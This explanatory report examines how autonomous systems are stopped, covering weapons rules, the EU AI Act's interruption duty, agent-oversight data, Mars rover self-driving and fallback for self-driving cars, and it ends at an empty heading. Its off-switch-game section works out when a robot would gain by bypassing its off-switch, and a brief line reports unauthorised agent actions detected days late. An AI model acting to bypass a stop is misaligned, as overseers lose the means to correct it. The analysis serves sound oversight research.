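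A weapon's category can depend on how soldiers use it as well as how engineers built it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril. They can carry out a whole mission by themselves while an operator supervises and can intervene, which would make them operator-supervised autonomous weapons. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, the operator makes the final decision to attack or abort, which makes the drones semi-autonomous in practice. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, they can operate at level 6, but their users keep them at level 5.

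Supervision can also end during a flight. Just Security mentions the V2U, a Russian drone that can operate where radio control is unavailable and can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator. If a supervised drone flew into the same area, it would lose its radio link and its supervisor could no longer stop it. A rule that requires an override therefore needs to specify what the weapon does when the override stops working.

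The January 2023 wording of these definitions may soon change, if it hasn't already. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, dated 5 June 2026, the White House ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed on 3 September.

The European Union's AI Act likewise treats a stop as something to add to an autonomous system. Article 14, which contains the "stop" button requirement for high-risk systems, requires human oversight to match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, so more autonomy calls for more oversight. The people in charge must be able to interrupt the system while it runs, and the article lists this separately from the power to decide not to use the system in a particular situation and the power to disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output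 too readily.

Companies do not have to comply with Article 14 yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

### The off-switch game

A machine that pursues a goal might have a reason to avoid being stopped, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell worked out when a machine would do better to leave its off-switch working.

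In the off-switch game, a robot can take an action but is uncertain how much that action is worth to a particular person. It can act at once, which bypasses the off-switch, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's payoff is the same as the person's, so its goal is to do what is good for the person.

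Suppose the action is worth +10 with a probability of 0.6 and −10 with a probability of 0.4. If the robot acts at once, it can expect

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

If it waits, and the person always makes the right decision, the good action goes ahead and the bad one does not. The robot can then expect

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The off-switch is worth 4 points to the robot, which is the 10-point loss it avoids multiplied by the 40% chance of that loss. Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. The good action goes ahead with a probability of only 1 − *e*, and the bad one goes ahead with probability *e*. Waiting is now worth

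0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.4 × (−10) × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

If the person is wrong a tenth of the time, waiting is worth 5, much more than the 2 from acting at once. At *e* = 0.4 the two are worth the same. If the person is wrong more often than that, the robot does better to bypass the off-switch.

A more confident robot has less to gain from waiting. If it believes that the action is good with a probability of 0.95, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so it should wait only if the person errs less than 5% of the time. When the possible gain and loss are equal and the robot thinks the action is more likely good than bad, it should wait only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting, and if the person ever errs, waiting is worse than acting.

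The value of waiting also depends on which kind of error the person makes. Let *n* be the probability that the person stops a good action and *m* the probability that the person allows a bad one. Waiting is worth 6 − 6*n* − 4*m*. Someone who approves everything out of habit has *n* = 0 and *m* = 1, so waiting is worth 2, the same as if there were no off-switch. Someone who stops everything has *n* = 1 and *m* = 0, so waiting is worth nothing.

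The model makes several strong assumptions:

- The robot and the person want the same thing, and the robot cannot mislead the person about the action.
- The robot knows how often the person errs.
- Waiting costs nothing. A robotaxi that waited for approval before every lane change would not get far.
- The person decides before the action begins, which makes this a veto, and switching the robot off is always worth 0. A robot that has already poured half a bottle of acid into a tank is in a different position.

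The robot's confidence must also be justified. Suppose the action has a 0.6 probability of being good, but the robot believes it is 0.95, and the person is wrong a tenth of the time. The robot calculates an expected value of 9 for acting and 8.5 for waiting, so it acts, although the true values are 2 and 5. An overconfident robot will therefore bypass the off-switch when it most needs correction. So if an engineer can fit a switch that the robot cannot bypass, the model gives no reason to leave the decision to the robot.

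Still, the game shows that a robot can act on its own assessment and also be open to being stopped by someone else. When the robot waits, it does so because it has worked out that the person may know better. The person's power then depends on the robot's own choice, like the power of the friend with the key to the drinks cupboard. If engineers fit a switch that the robot cannot bypass, the person can stop the robot whatever it works out.

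### How people stop a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence of how people use these powers. The company studied its own coding agent, Claude Code, from late 2025 to early 2026. By default, users must approve each action. They can instead turn on automatic approval for everything, and they can interrupt the agent while it works.

Experienced users were more likely than newer users both to let the agent act without asking and to interrupt it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts work to when it next stops), while more experienced users did so in around 9%.

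Anthropic takes experienced users' higher interruption rate as a sign that they monitor the agent actively instead of checking each step. That is plausible, but the company acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks and that the default settings push beginners towards approving each action individually. A beginner who dislikes a proposed action can refuse it without interrupting the agent, so beginners' lower interruption rate doesn't show that they stop the agent less often. People who go on to complete 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

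Users mostly interrupted the agent to steer it, not to deal with an emergency. In 32% of cases they stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

The agent also stopped itself, and on complex tasks it paused to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Its most common reason for stopping itself, at 35%, was to let the user choose between approaches. Anthropic describes this as the agent limiting its own autonomy, but acknowledges in a footnote that stopping to ask is itself a form of agency. The footnote seems right, because a stop that comes from the agent's assessment of its own uncertainty is one of the better candidates for a stop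 that belongs to the agent. Anthropic also warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

Anthropic's figures do not show whether interruptions came in time. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between autumn 2025 and January 2026. An agent with automatic approval can do a great deal in 45 minutes before a user looks at the screen. A separate sample of nearly a million actions, by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models, is more reassuring, since only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. However, Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data by hand.

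Anthropic concludes that rules should not require a person to approve every action, and should focus on whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. The company is not neutral, since it sells the agent and benefits if customers find it convenient. But the off-switch game supports part of its argument, because a user who approves everything out of habit provides no more protection than no user at all. Article 14 would generally allow the kind of oversight Anthropic proposes, since it requires that a person be able to interrupt a high-risk system but does not require them to approve each step.

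## Do complex decisions require delegated autonomy?

Anthropic's case against approving every action is one version of a common argument, that machines need autonomy because people cannot keep up with the decisions. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, puts it briefly: the speed and complexity of decisions in fields such as healthcare and transport have led people to cede more and more autonomy to computers. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

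1. Some decisions are too many, too fast, too remote or too unforeseeable for a person to make them one by one, or to write down the right response beforehand.
2. Someone or something must therefore make them where the information is.
3. Often only a machine is there.
4. So the machine must have discretion, the freedom to choose its own response.

A machine granted such discretion has delegated autonomy. The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), by a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, describes autonomy itself as the result of delegating a decision to an authorised entity that may act "within specific boundaries". The board thinks autonomy is valuable when decisions must be fast, data are plentiful or varied, communications are intermittent, actions are hard to coordinate, or missions are dangerous or very long. The argument from complexity has a stronger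 conclusion, that people have no alternative to delegating.

### Too fast, too many, too unforeseeable

Some decisions must be made faster than people can make them. According to the Defense Science Board, American card companies monitor more than 1,200 transactions a second with tools that identify fraud within 10 milliseconds. But a person who cannot make a decision in time may still be able to specify in advance how it should be made. An airbag, for example, responds faster than any driver could, but its designers left it no discretion.

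AOS, a company that sells autonomous software, uses a lift as its example of automation. The lift stops at the third floor for one passenger who could have taken the stairs, even if ten people are waiting in the lobby. It handles every call by a fixed rule, which people accept because it is easy to understand. Nobody needs the lift to consider how many people are waiting, although it would give better service if it did.

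When there are too many decisions for a person to make, the difficulty is often the time they would take. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes the head of a research group whose AI agent answers her letters, schedules her meetings and declines minor requests, handling dozens of items an hour. She could probably read each reply before it went out, but then the agent would save her little time. Checking only the overall pattern afterwards would not protect, for example, a colleague's unpublished results. She needs to delegate if she wants to save time, which is a weaker kind of need than the argument suggests.

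The best reason to give machines discretion is that some decisions are unforeseeable, and nobody can write a specific response to a situation that nobody has thought of. Nallur points out that designers cannot foresee everything their systems will meet, and that systems with fixed rules cope badly with novelty. However, designers can script one general response for all such situations, which is to stop and wait for instructions. The loom that halted when a thread broke did this. The approach works if the machine can detect that something is wrong, is safe when halted, and has time to wait.

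Waiting can also do harm. In one of Nallur's examples, a system chooses hospitals and routes for ambulances after a large accident, and asking a person to confirm each choice could slow treatment. The need for discretion therefore depends on how much harm a stop would do as well as on how complex the decision is.

### Driving on Mars

The case for delegation seems strongest when a machine is far away, and Mars is a good test case. The planet is on average about 225 million kilometres away, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars*, from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the rovers. A radio signal takes about twelve and a half minutes each way, so nobody can steer a rover from Earth in real time. For 28 years, human drivers have instead studied the terrain and sketched a route in advance, usually with waypoints no more than 100 metres apart.

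People can therefore decide from Earth where a rover goes, as long as they do so in advance. Curiosity, which landed in 2012, drove only about 6.2% of its distance autonomously, according to Robotics Center's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026). Its successor, Perseverance, has done most of its driving autonomously, though both rovers are about equally far from their drivers.

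Perseverance relies on a program called Enhanced Autonomous Navigation, or ENav. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* (2025) describes how ENav looks up to 15 metres ahead and picks a path without obstacles. According to Robotics Center, ENav assesses about 1,700 possible paths, typically within 6 metres of the rover, and ranks them by such factors as travel time and roughness. Because the rover's computer is slow, ENav runs its most demanding collision check on only the few highest-ranked paths. Engineers on Earth still plan each day's activities and mark areas that the rover must stay inside or keep out of.

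*Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) lists the distance the rover had driven in each mode by 11 December 2025.

| Mode | What the rover decides about its path | Distance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguarded | Nothing; it follows the path sent from Earth | 9.91 km | 23.4% |
| Guarded | Whether to stop at an obstacle | 0.26 km | 0.6% |
| Avoid all | How to steer round obstacles and forbidden areas | 31.86 km | 75.3% |

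JPL and the main text of the paper both put the autonomous share at over 90%, but the paper's table puts it at 75%, and Maimone and colleagues do not reconcile the two figures. On either figure, the rover chose its own way round obstacles for most of the distance.

In guarded mode, the rover halts if it sees an obstacle in its path and has almost no other discretion. This is workable so far from its controllers because a halted rover is usually safe and the rock will still be there the next day. But it is slow. Even if a controller answered at once, the exchange would take 25 minutes, long enough for the rover to drive nearly 40 metres at its usual rate of about 93 metres an hour. In practice, people plan its drives a day or more at a time, so each stop can delay it far longer.

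Delegating driving decisions to a Mars rover lets it cover more distance. With its self-driving system, Perseverance crossed a boulder field in about a third of the time that other NASA rovers would have taken, according to JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA’s Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023). In June 2026 it completed a marathon, 42.195 kilometres, after five years and four months. The earlier rover Opportunity took eleven years and two months, according to JPL's *NASA’s HiRISE Captures Perseverance Marking a Milestone on Mars* (2026). Self-driving does not account for the whole difference. In explaining why Perseverance also outpaced Curiosity, Maimone and colleagues mention a mission plan that allows long drives between sampling sites.

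When the terrain was most complex, driving decisions sometimes went back to people, who had time to think. For two months in the spring of 2024, Perseverance could not use its self-driving system at all because the ground was too rocky or tilted by more than 16 degrees, the limit engineers had set. The engineers later raised the limit and changed the software so the rover could drive itself on steeper slopes.

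### Where is the information?

The claim that decisions belong where the information is depends on the information all being in one place. NASA divides decisions between the Perseverance rover and its team on Earth. The rover has the best view of the rocks in front of its wheels, and the team would steer badly from yesterday's pictures. But the team knows which rocks might hold traces of ancient life and how much wear the motors can take over the next decade, and the rover would choose its samples badly using only its view of the ground ahead.

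A machine can also make excellent decisions on the spot and still fail to do what its user most wants. In an example that Baum and colleagues take from the philosopher Giulio Mecacci, a self-driving car brakes, merges and yields correctly, but drives quickly when its owner wanted above all to get home safely. The car has all the information it needs about the traffic, but not about her priorities. She can specify those beforehand and still let the car decide when to change lanes.

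Companies also share out decisions in this way. AOS describes a board that sets a target, a general manager who turns it into a plan, and departments that each run their own part and refer problems upwards when they affect the rest of the firm. It recommends the same arrangement for machines. But a manager can ask a subordinate whether he understands why a task matters, and correct him in conversation, which Baum and colleagues emphasise and the comparison leaves out. People have less reason to trust an AI agent's answer, so they have to state more of their priorities in advance.

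### When delegation pays

Economists have studied when someone should hand a decision to a better-informed agent. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the decision). A manager who has the right to decide but lacks the information will often approve whatever her subordinate proposes, which gives him the real authority. Similarly, when a user approves every step of a coding agent's work without reading it, the agent has the real authority.

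Wouter Dessein, in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), compared delegating a decision to an agent with asking him for advice. If the agent's aims differ from the principal's, he will slant his advice. The principal knows this and discounts it, so some of his information is lost. Dessein showed that she does better to let him decide, as long as their aims don't differ too much relative to her uncertainty.

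A simple model shows why. Suppose the right action is a number that varies from case to case with standard deviation *s*, and that a wrong action costs the square of its distance from the right one. A principal who knows only the average does best to choose the average every time, and her expected loss is *s*². The agent sees the right action in each case but always misses it by *b*, because his aims are biased, so delegating to him costs *b*². Delegation pays whenever

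*b* < *s*.

In an invented example where *s* = 3 and *b* = 1, the principal loses 9 by deciding herself and 1 by delegating, because her ignorance causes a larger loss than the agent's bias.

Machines have biases in this sense even if they have no interests of their own. According to the Defense Science Board, many airliner accidents in the 1990s that involved automation happened when the crew and the flight computer had different goals. The crew might be trying to stay on the path down to the runway while the computer was still carrying out a go-around (breaking off the landing and climbing away) that the pilots no longer wanted.

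The model so far leaves out disasters. Suppose that in 2% of cases the machine fails in a way that costs 500. Delegating now has an expected loss of

1 + 0.02 × 500 = 11,

which is worse than the 9 that the principal loses by deciding in ignorance. Now give the machine a stop that catches 80% of these failures, at a cost of 5 for each one caught. The expected loss falls to

1 + 0.02 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 500) = 3.08.

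The table adds two worse stops. All the numbers are invented.

| Arrangement | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| The principal decides without the information | 9 |
| The machine decides and never fails badly | 1 |
| The machine decides, with a 2% chance of a failure costing 500 | 11 |
| The same machine, with a stop that catches 80% of failures at a cost of 5 each | 3.08 |
| The same, but the stop comes after half the damage, so each one caught costs 250 | 7 |
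| The same, but the stop catches only 10% of failures, at a cost of 5 each | 10.01 |

In this example, the principal should keep the decision unless a stop can catch enough of the machine's failures. Delegation becomes the better choice once the stop catches just over a fifth of them, so a stop that catches 80% is more than enough. The stop therefore makes the machine's discretion worth granting, though people often speak as if the two were opposed.

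Dessein also showed that a principal who delegates but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who gives it up, unless the principal's and agent's aims differ extremely. An agent who expects a veto will propose what an uninformed principal is likely to accept, which wastes the agent's knowledge. The stop in the example does not have this problem because it responds to failures and the machine does not change its choices to avoid being stopped. An agent that could predict its supervisor's reactions might well change its choices, and the calculation would then overstate the value of the stop.

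The model also assumes that the principal must either decide in ignorance or delegate. She could sometimes inform herself instead, as the head of the research group does when she reads every draft. If reading each draft reduces her payoff by less than 3.08, she should go on reading. She may also be able to leave the task undone.

### Failures that nobody foresaw

Complexity makes good instructions hard to write, but it also makes failures hard to foresee. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) concedes that designers and commanders do not fully understand the effects of adding autonomy to a mission. It warns of "brittle" systems that work well in the situations their designers understood and fail in others, and links new kinds of failure in more autonomous weapons to deaths from friendly fire. The board's later study did not examine catastrophic failures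 in any depth, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Autonomous Military Technology at a “Tipping Point”*.

This objection is serious because the better choice in the model depends on the probability of failure, which people don't know for a complex system. Without a stop, delegation is better only if the failure rate is below 1.6%. An engineer who estimated 1% when the true rate was 3% would make a serious mistake by delegating. With the stop that catches 80% of failures, delegation remains better until the failure rate reaches about 7.7%, so delegating would still be the right choice despite the engineer's error.

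That reply works only if the stop catches failures nobody expected. Some stops can, because they respond to an effect without identifying its cause. The Perseverance rover uses its cameras to measure how far it has actually moved, and halts if its wheels are slipping too much. Maimone and colleagues report that on the way up the rim of Jezero Crater, its planners chose a slope that looked easy but turned out to be loose. The stop ended drive after drive early because it responded to the slipping itself and did not depend on the planners' judgment of the ground.

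A stop like this also produces false alarms. Higher up, Perseverance reached about 75 metres of ground so featureless that its cameras had nothing to track. The measurement failed 34 times, and two drives ended early although the ground was firm. For the next drive, the planners suspended the usual rule and required a successful measurement only once every 20 metres. They chose that distance because the rover should be able to free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward. The planners could change the terms on which the rover was allowed to continue because they knew the consequences of a missed failure.

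Stopping a system can prevent harm only if the failure is detected in time. Wheel slip is apparent immediately, but some failures look like normal work until the harm is done. In July 2026, OpenAI identified unauthorised actions by its own agents only days after they happened.

### Supervisors out of practice

When people are left to notice a machine's failures, automation makes them worse at it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, which tends to be the most difficult part. The operator is supposed to watch the machine and take over when it fails, but people are poor at watching for something that rarely happens, and their skills fade without use. They have to take over when something has already gone wrong and they need more skill than usual. A very reliable system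 may therefore require the most spending on training, because its operators get so little practice.

Supervisors may also lose track of how good the machine is. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this masking. If an agent gets two-thirds of its tasks right and a reviewer corrects 70% of its errors, 90% of the finished work is right. If the agent deteriorates until it gets only half its tasks right, the finished work is still 85% right, and a manager who looks only at that will see a slight dip. Azevedo proposes recording how often the agent succeeds before anyone corrects it, and basing its authority on that figure. The evidence comes mostly from simulations, though the arithmetic doesn't depend on them.

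Bainbridge's objection applies more strongly to taking over a task than to stopping it. A person who has forgotten how to weld can still press a button to stop a robot arm, and if the arm then stands still, she needs to do nothing more. But turning off the autopilot doesn't help a pilot who has forgotten how to fly by hand, because the plane still has to be flown. When halting is safe, a supervisor only needs to notice the problem and react, and a device can often do that for her. Otherwise someone has to be able to carry on the task, and people gradually lose that ability when they delegate the work.

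Practice helps people keep their skills. Perseverance's planners still choose the exact path for nearly a quarter of the rover's driving, mostly for reasons unrelated to training, but doing so presumably keeps them good at it. They also have hours to work out what went wrong, while an operator in a control room or a driver at motorway speed has much less time.

### Discretion over what?

People who argue that complex tasks require autonomy tend to treat it as a single quantity, with some tasks needing more than others. Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues disputed this idea in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). They distinguished self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A machine can have one without the other, so a machine that can do a task without help may still be under outside control.

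The Defense Science Board had reached a similar view in 2012, when it advised the Pentagon to stop using "levels of autonomy". A mission involves many simultaneous functions, and people may delegate some to the machine and control others themselves, so one system can be at several levels at once. Using levels also leads designers to concentrate on the machine and neglect how people will work with it. As a result, the board found, some systems in the field needed extra staff to work around their limitations.

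If autonomy can be divided in this way, a complex decision justifies giving a machine discretion only over the part that people cannot make or script. Letting Perseverance choose a path between boulders does not justify letting it choose which crater to explore. An ambulance service can let a computer pick the fastest route without also letting it decide which patients to treat first. People who sell autonomous systems and people who fear them both have some reason to blur this distinction, because autonomy sounds more impressive as a whole than in parts. Scales such as Feng and colleagues' may still be useful for comparing agents that do similar work, provided that nobody treats a level as permission to make every kind of decision.

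### The case against full autonomy

Some researchers accept that machines may need discretion but argue that nobody should build fully autonomous ones. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risks to people increase as users hand over more control. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* opposes systems that set their own objectives without responsible human oversight. It argues that a ban on them should not lapse once the technology matures, because some of its arguments, such as the existential threat, have no time limit.

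The argument from complexity does not support full autonomy in that sense. Unforeseen rocks are a reason to let a rover adapt its path, but not to let it adopt a new purpose. The Defense Science Board, which wants the armed forces to adopt autonomy faster, draws nearly the same line. It holds that only humans should be able to change a mission's parameters or the rules of engagement. It also expects something to go wrong eventually, and requires that people or other machines be able to correct or stop what the system is doing.

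Even when people agree about goals, they face a harder disagreement about oversight. If they delegate decisions because they cannot follow them, it is not obvious how they can oversee them. Baum and colleagues suggest doing much of the oversight beforehand. The head of the research group writes down rules, priorities and the conditions under which the agent must stop and consult her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the instructions. She is responsible for the results but no longer has to watch the agent work. This seems right for letters and meetings, where the agent can wait for her and she can usually repair a mistake. It helps less when a single bad action can cause irreparable harm, because she can revise the instructions only after the harm is done.

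*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* argues that a weapon that can adapt but cannot set its own objectives is already dangerous if nobody responsible oversees it. The Defense Science Board imagines a system that would control a "rapid-fire exchange of cyber weapons and defenses", finding and exploiting unknown flaws. No person could follow such an exchange, so the argument from complexity fully applies. But a person could hardly stop it in time either, and without an effective stop, the example with invented numbers favours keeping the decision. A defender under attack at that speed may have to respond by machine, but she can still limit the machine to responses that someone can undo, such as disconnecting a computer from the network, and decide on any counter-attack herself.

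## How is a self-driving vehicle designed to stop?

A Mars rover that stops in front of a rock can wait there until the next day, but a car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway obstructs the traffic behind it. Designers of self-driving vehicles must therefore decide in advance who will bring the vehicle to safety when its driving system cannot continue, and where it should stop.

### Who brings the vehicle to safety?

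Engineers usually classify driving automation by the six levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, a standard better known as J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers, wrote it jointly with the International Organization for Standardization. SAE's April 2021 edition was still current in March 2026.

The levels are more accurately read as a division of duties, above all the duty to bring the vehicle to safety when the system cannot go on, though many people read them as a measure of how capable a car is. The standard calls what happens then the fallback. A fallback is necessary when a failure prevents the system from driving reliably, or when the vehicle leaves the system's operational design domain, the conditions for which the manufacturer designed it, such as motorways in good weather or one district of a city. A fallback often ends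 in a minimal risk condition, "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

| Level | Who drives while the system is on | Who performs the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The driver | The driver |
| 1 | The driver, while the system either steers or controls the speed | The driver |
| 2 | The system steers and controls the speed; the driver watches the road and supervises | The driver |
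| 3 | The system, within its domain | A person who is ready to take over |
| 4 | The system, within its domain | The system |
| 5 | The system, wherever an ordinary driver could drive | The system |

At Level 3, the person does not have to watch the road but must respond when the system issues a request to intervene. The system keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. The person's fallback may be to stop the car or to keep driving. For example, if a system designed for traffic jams reaches a crash scene it cannot handle, the person may take the wheel and steer around the crash.

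At Level 4 nobody has to respond to an alert. If a passenger sleeps through one at the end of a motorway, the system performs the fallback itself. In one of the standard's examples, a driverless vehicle in a city centre develops a fault, turns on its hazard lights, drives to the shoulder, parks and calls for help. A Level 5 system does the same without limits on place or weather, although it must still stop when no ordinary driver could continue, as in a white-out snowstorm.

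Some Level 3 systems can pull over by themselves when there is a free shoulder, but they remain at Level 3 because they rely on a person when no shoulder is free. The levels also reflect how the manufacturer designed the system, regardless of what happens on a particular drive. A person who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still its "fallback-ready user", though by Frankfurt's standard he has stopped guiding the car.

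A higher level of automation does not imply a more capable system. According to SAE International, shuttles on enclosed courses, such as those at airports, have operated at Level 4 for decades, while driving on open roads in bad weather at Level 3 is much harder. A car that brakes by itself for a pedestrian may still be at Level 0, because emergency braking lasts only a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged.

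### Why the standard avoids the word "autonomous"

In its standard, SAE International advises against calling any of these vehicles autonomous. Researchers in robotics and AI have long used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, but in casual use it came to mean much the same as "automated". SAE objects that this usage obscures how much a vehicle depends on others. A vehicle that needs outside data or cooperation for important functions should be called cooperative rather than autonomous. SAE adds that autonomy in law means self-governance, whereas even the most advanced driving systems follow algorithms and obey their users' commands.

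The point about dependence is a good one, because a robotaxi that needs remote staff to give it a path around roadworks does all the driving itself but could not have finished the trip alone. The point about self-governance is also correct, but it rules out only autonomy in the Kantian sense, which few people have in mind when they talk about cars, and a robotaxi still has operational autonomy.

Regulators still use the word "autonomous" for some cars that need a human driver. *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles' rules for putting such vehicles into public use, covers Level 3 cars, whose drivers must be ready to take over.

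The standard also avoids the word "control". Saying that a driver "does not have control" may suggest that people have lost all authority over the car, when the driver may only have handed over the steering and can take it back.

### The arithmetic of braking

A vehicle's stopping distance has two parts. During the reaction time *t* the vehicle continues at its original speed *v*, and then it brakes with deceleration *a*. The total distance is

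*d* = *vt* + *v*² / 2*a*.

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) and decelerating at 7 m/s² needs 13.8 metres to brake to a stop. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels another 20.8 metres before the brakes engage, so the car stops after about 35 metres. With a system that reacts in 0.5 seconds, it stops after about 21 metres.

| Speed | Braking alone | Total with a 0.5 s reaction | Total with a 1.5 s reaction |
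|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 5 m | 9 m | 17 m |
| 50 km/h | 14 m | 21 m | 35 m |
| 100 km/h | 55 m | 69 m | 97 m |

Doubling the speed doubles the distance covered during the reaction time but quadruples the braking distance. A quick reaction therefore saves a larger share of the total stopping distance at town speeds than at motorway speeds.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. A self-driving system that reacts in half a second stops the car about 4 metres short of her. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react has about 4 metres left when he begins to brake, and hits her at roughly 42 km/h.

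*Autonomes Fahren* (Maurer, Gerdes and colleagues, 2015), a German volume on automated driving, turns the calculation round and asks how fast a car may go if it must always be able to stop. A pedestrian steps off the kerb 3 metres to the side of the car and walks towards its path at 1.4 metres per second, so she reaches it in about 2.1 seconds. A car that has to stand still by then can travel at no more than

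*v* = *a*(2.1 − *t*).

An average driver, with a reaction time of 1 second and a deceleration of 5 m/s², should not exceed 20 km/h. A hypothetical automated vehicle with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 7 m/s² could travel at about 40 km/h.

This comparison assumes that the automated vehicle both reacts faster and brakes harder than the driver. If the driver also braked at 7 m/s², she could travel at about 28 km/h, so a good part of the automated vehicle's advantage comes from its braking. The comparison also assumes that both vehicles have a clear view of the pedestrian. The automated vehicle's faster reaction does not help if its system fails to recognise what is in front of it.

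### Why a person cannot take over in time

At 50 km/h, the automated vehicle in the first example comes to a stop two and a half seconds after the pedestrian appears. A remote operator could not stop it as quickly, because the camera images have to reach her, she has to notice the pedestrian and react, and her command has to travel back. With no connection delay, an operator with an ordinary driver's reaction time would need the same 35 metres to stop the car as a driver inside it. Each tenth of a second of delay adds 1.4 metres, so with a total delay of half a second, the car would need about 42 metres.

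A person inside the car who has been doing something else does no better. *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, a chapter in the same 2015 volume, cites simulator experiments in which drivers needed up to 40 seconds to regain situational awareness, depending on what they had been doing, such as reading or napping. Accidents typically allow 1 or 2 seconds to react. In 40 seconds, a car travels about 560 metres at 50 km/h and 1.1 kilometres at 100 km/h.

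The 40 seconds is the upper end of the range, and drivers can usually take the wheel long before they fully understand the traffic around them. But even a driver who needs only 5 seconds travels 69 metres at 50 km/h before responding. A Level 3 system must therefore brake for the pedestrian without the driver's help, and the standard includes avoiding crashes in the system's function. The system can hand over to a person only when it can anticipate the problem, as at the end of a motorway, or when it can keep the car safe while the person gets ready.

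Level 2 has no such grace period, because the driver is supposed to be watching all the time. Bainbridge's point that people are poor at watching for rare failures applies fully here. In the National Academies' *The Ethics of Automation*, Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, describes a driver on a boring road who could not realistically pay attention without driving, but is still responsible if the car crashes. He calls this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

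### Where should the vehicle stop?

Emergency braking is only one kind of stop. When a sensor fails or fog comes down, the system often has time to choose between stopping where it is and driving somewhere safer. SAE International allows a vehicle to reach a "minimal risk condition" by stopping in its lane, moving out of traffic, or even returning to the depot automatically, depending on the failure and the surroundings.

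Each choice puts different people at risk. A car that stops in its lane needs the fewest working parts, but the drivers behind may run into it, and it may block an ambulance. A car that pulls over has to cross other lanes with an impaired system, and may meet a cyclist or a stranded motorist at the roadside. Driving on exposes everybody along the way to a defective vehicle, although the system can reduce the danger by going slowly, which engineers call limp-home mode.

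An invented example shows how the choice depends on distance. Suppose a car loses one of its sensors on a road without a shoulder. While it stands in the lane, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious crash each minute, and a recovery truck takes 20 minutes to arrive. The total risk of stopping is about 20 in 10,000. Driving on slowly is four times as dangerous per minute, but there is a lay-by 2 minutes ahead where the car would be almost completely safe. The total risk of driving on is then about

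2 × 4 = 8 in 10,000,

so the car should go on. If the lay-by were 6 minutes away, the risk would rise to 24 in 10,000, and the car should stop at once. A system that always halted as soon as it detected a fault would make the wrong choice in the first case, and one that always looked for a lay-by would make the wrong choice in the second.

A minimal risk condition is not always safe. A car stopped in a motorway lane is stable and may be in the best position it could reach, but somebody may still crash into it.

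The driving system must also be working to pull the vehicle over, so engineers provide backups, such as a second power source or a spare computing module, which need to last only until the vehicle reaches a suitable place. In case the driving system fails completely, some vehicles have what the standard calls a failure mitigation strategy, a function of the vehicle itself that brings it to a controlled stop in its path. This function, which is similar to a watchdog timer, can also stop a Level 3 car whose user ignores a request to intervene for too long.

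California's rules largely let manufacturers choose which manoeuvre a vehicle uses to stop. They must describe how the vehicle will come to a controlled stop after a dangerous failure of the driving system. According to the California DMV, the description must cover how the vehicle will move a safe distance from the active lanes "to the extent practicable", and which systems will let it keep going until it reaches a place where it can stop.

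### Who can order a stop?

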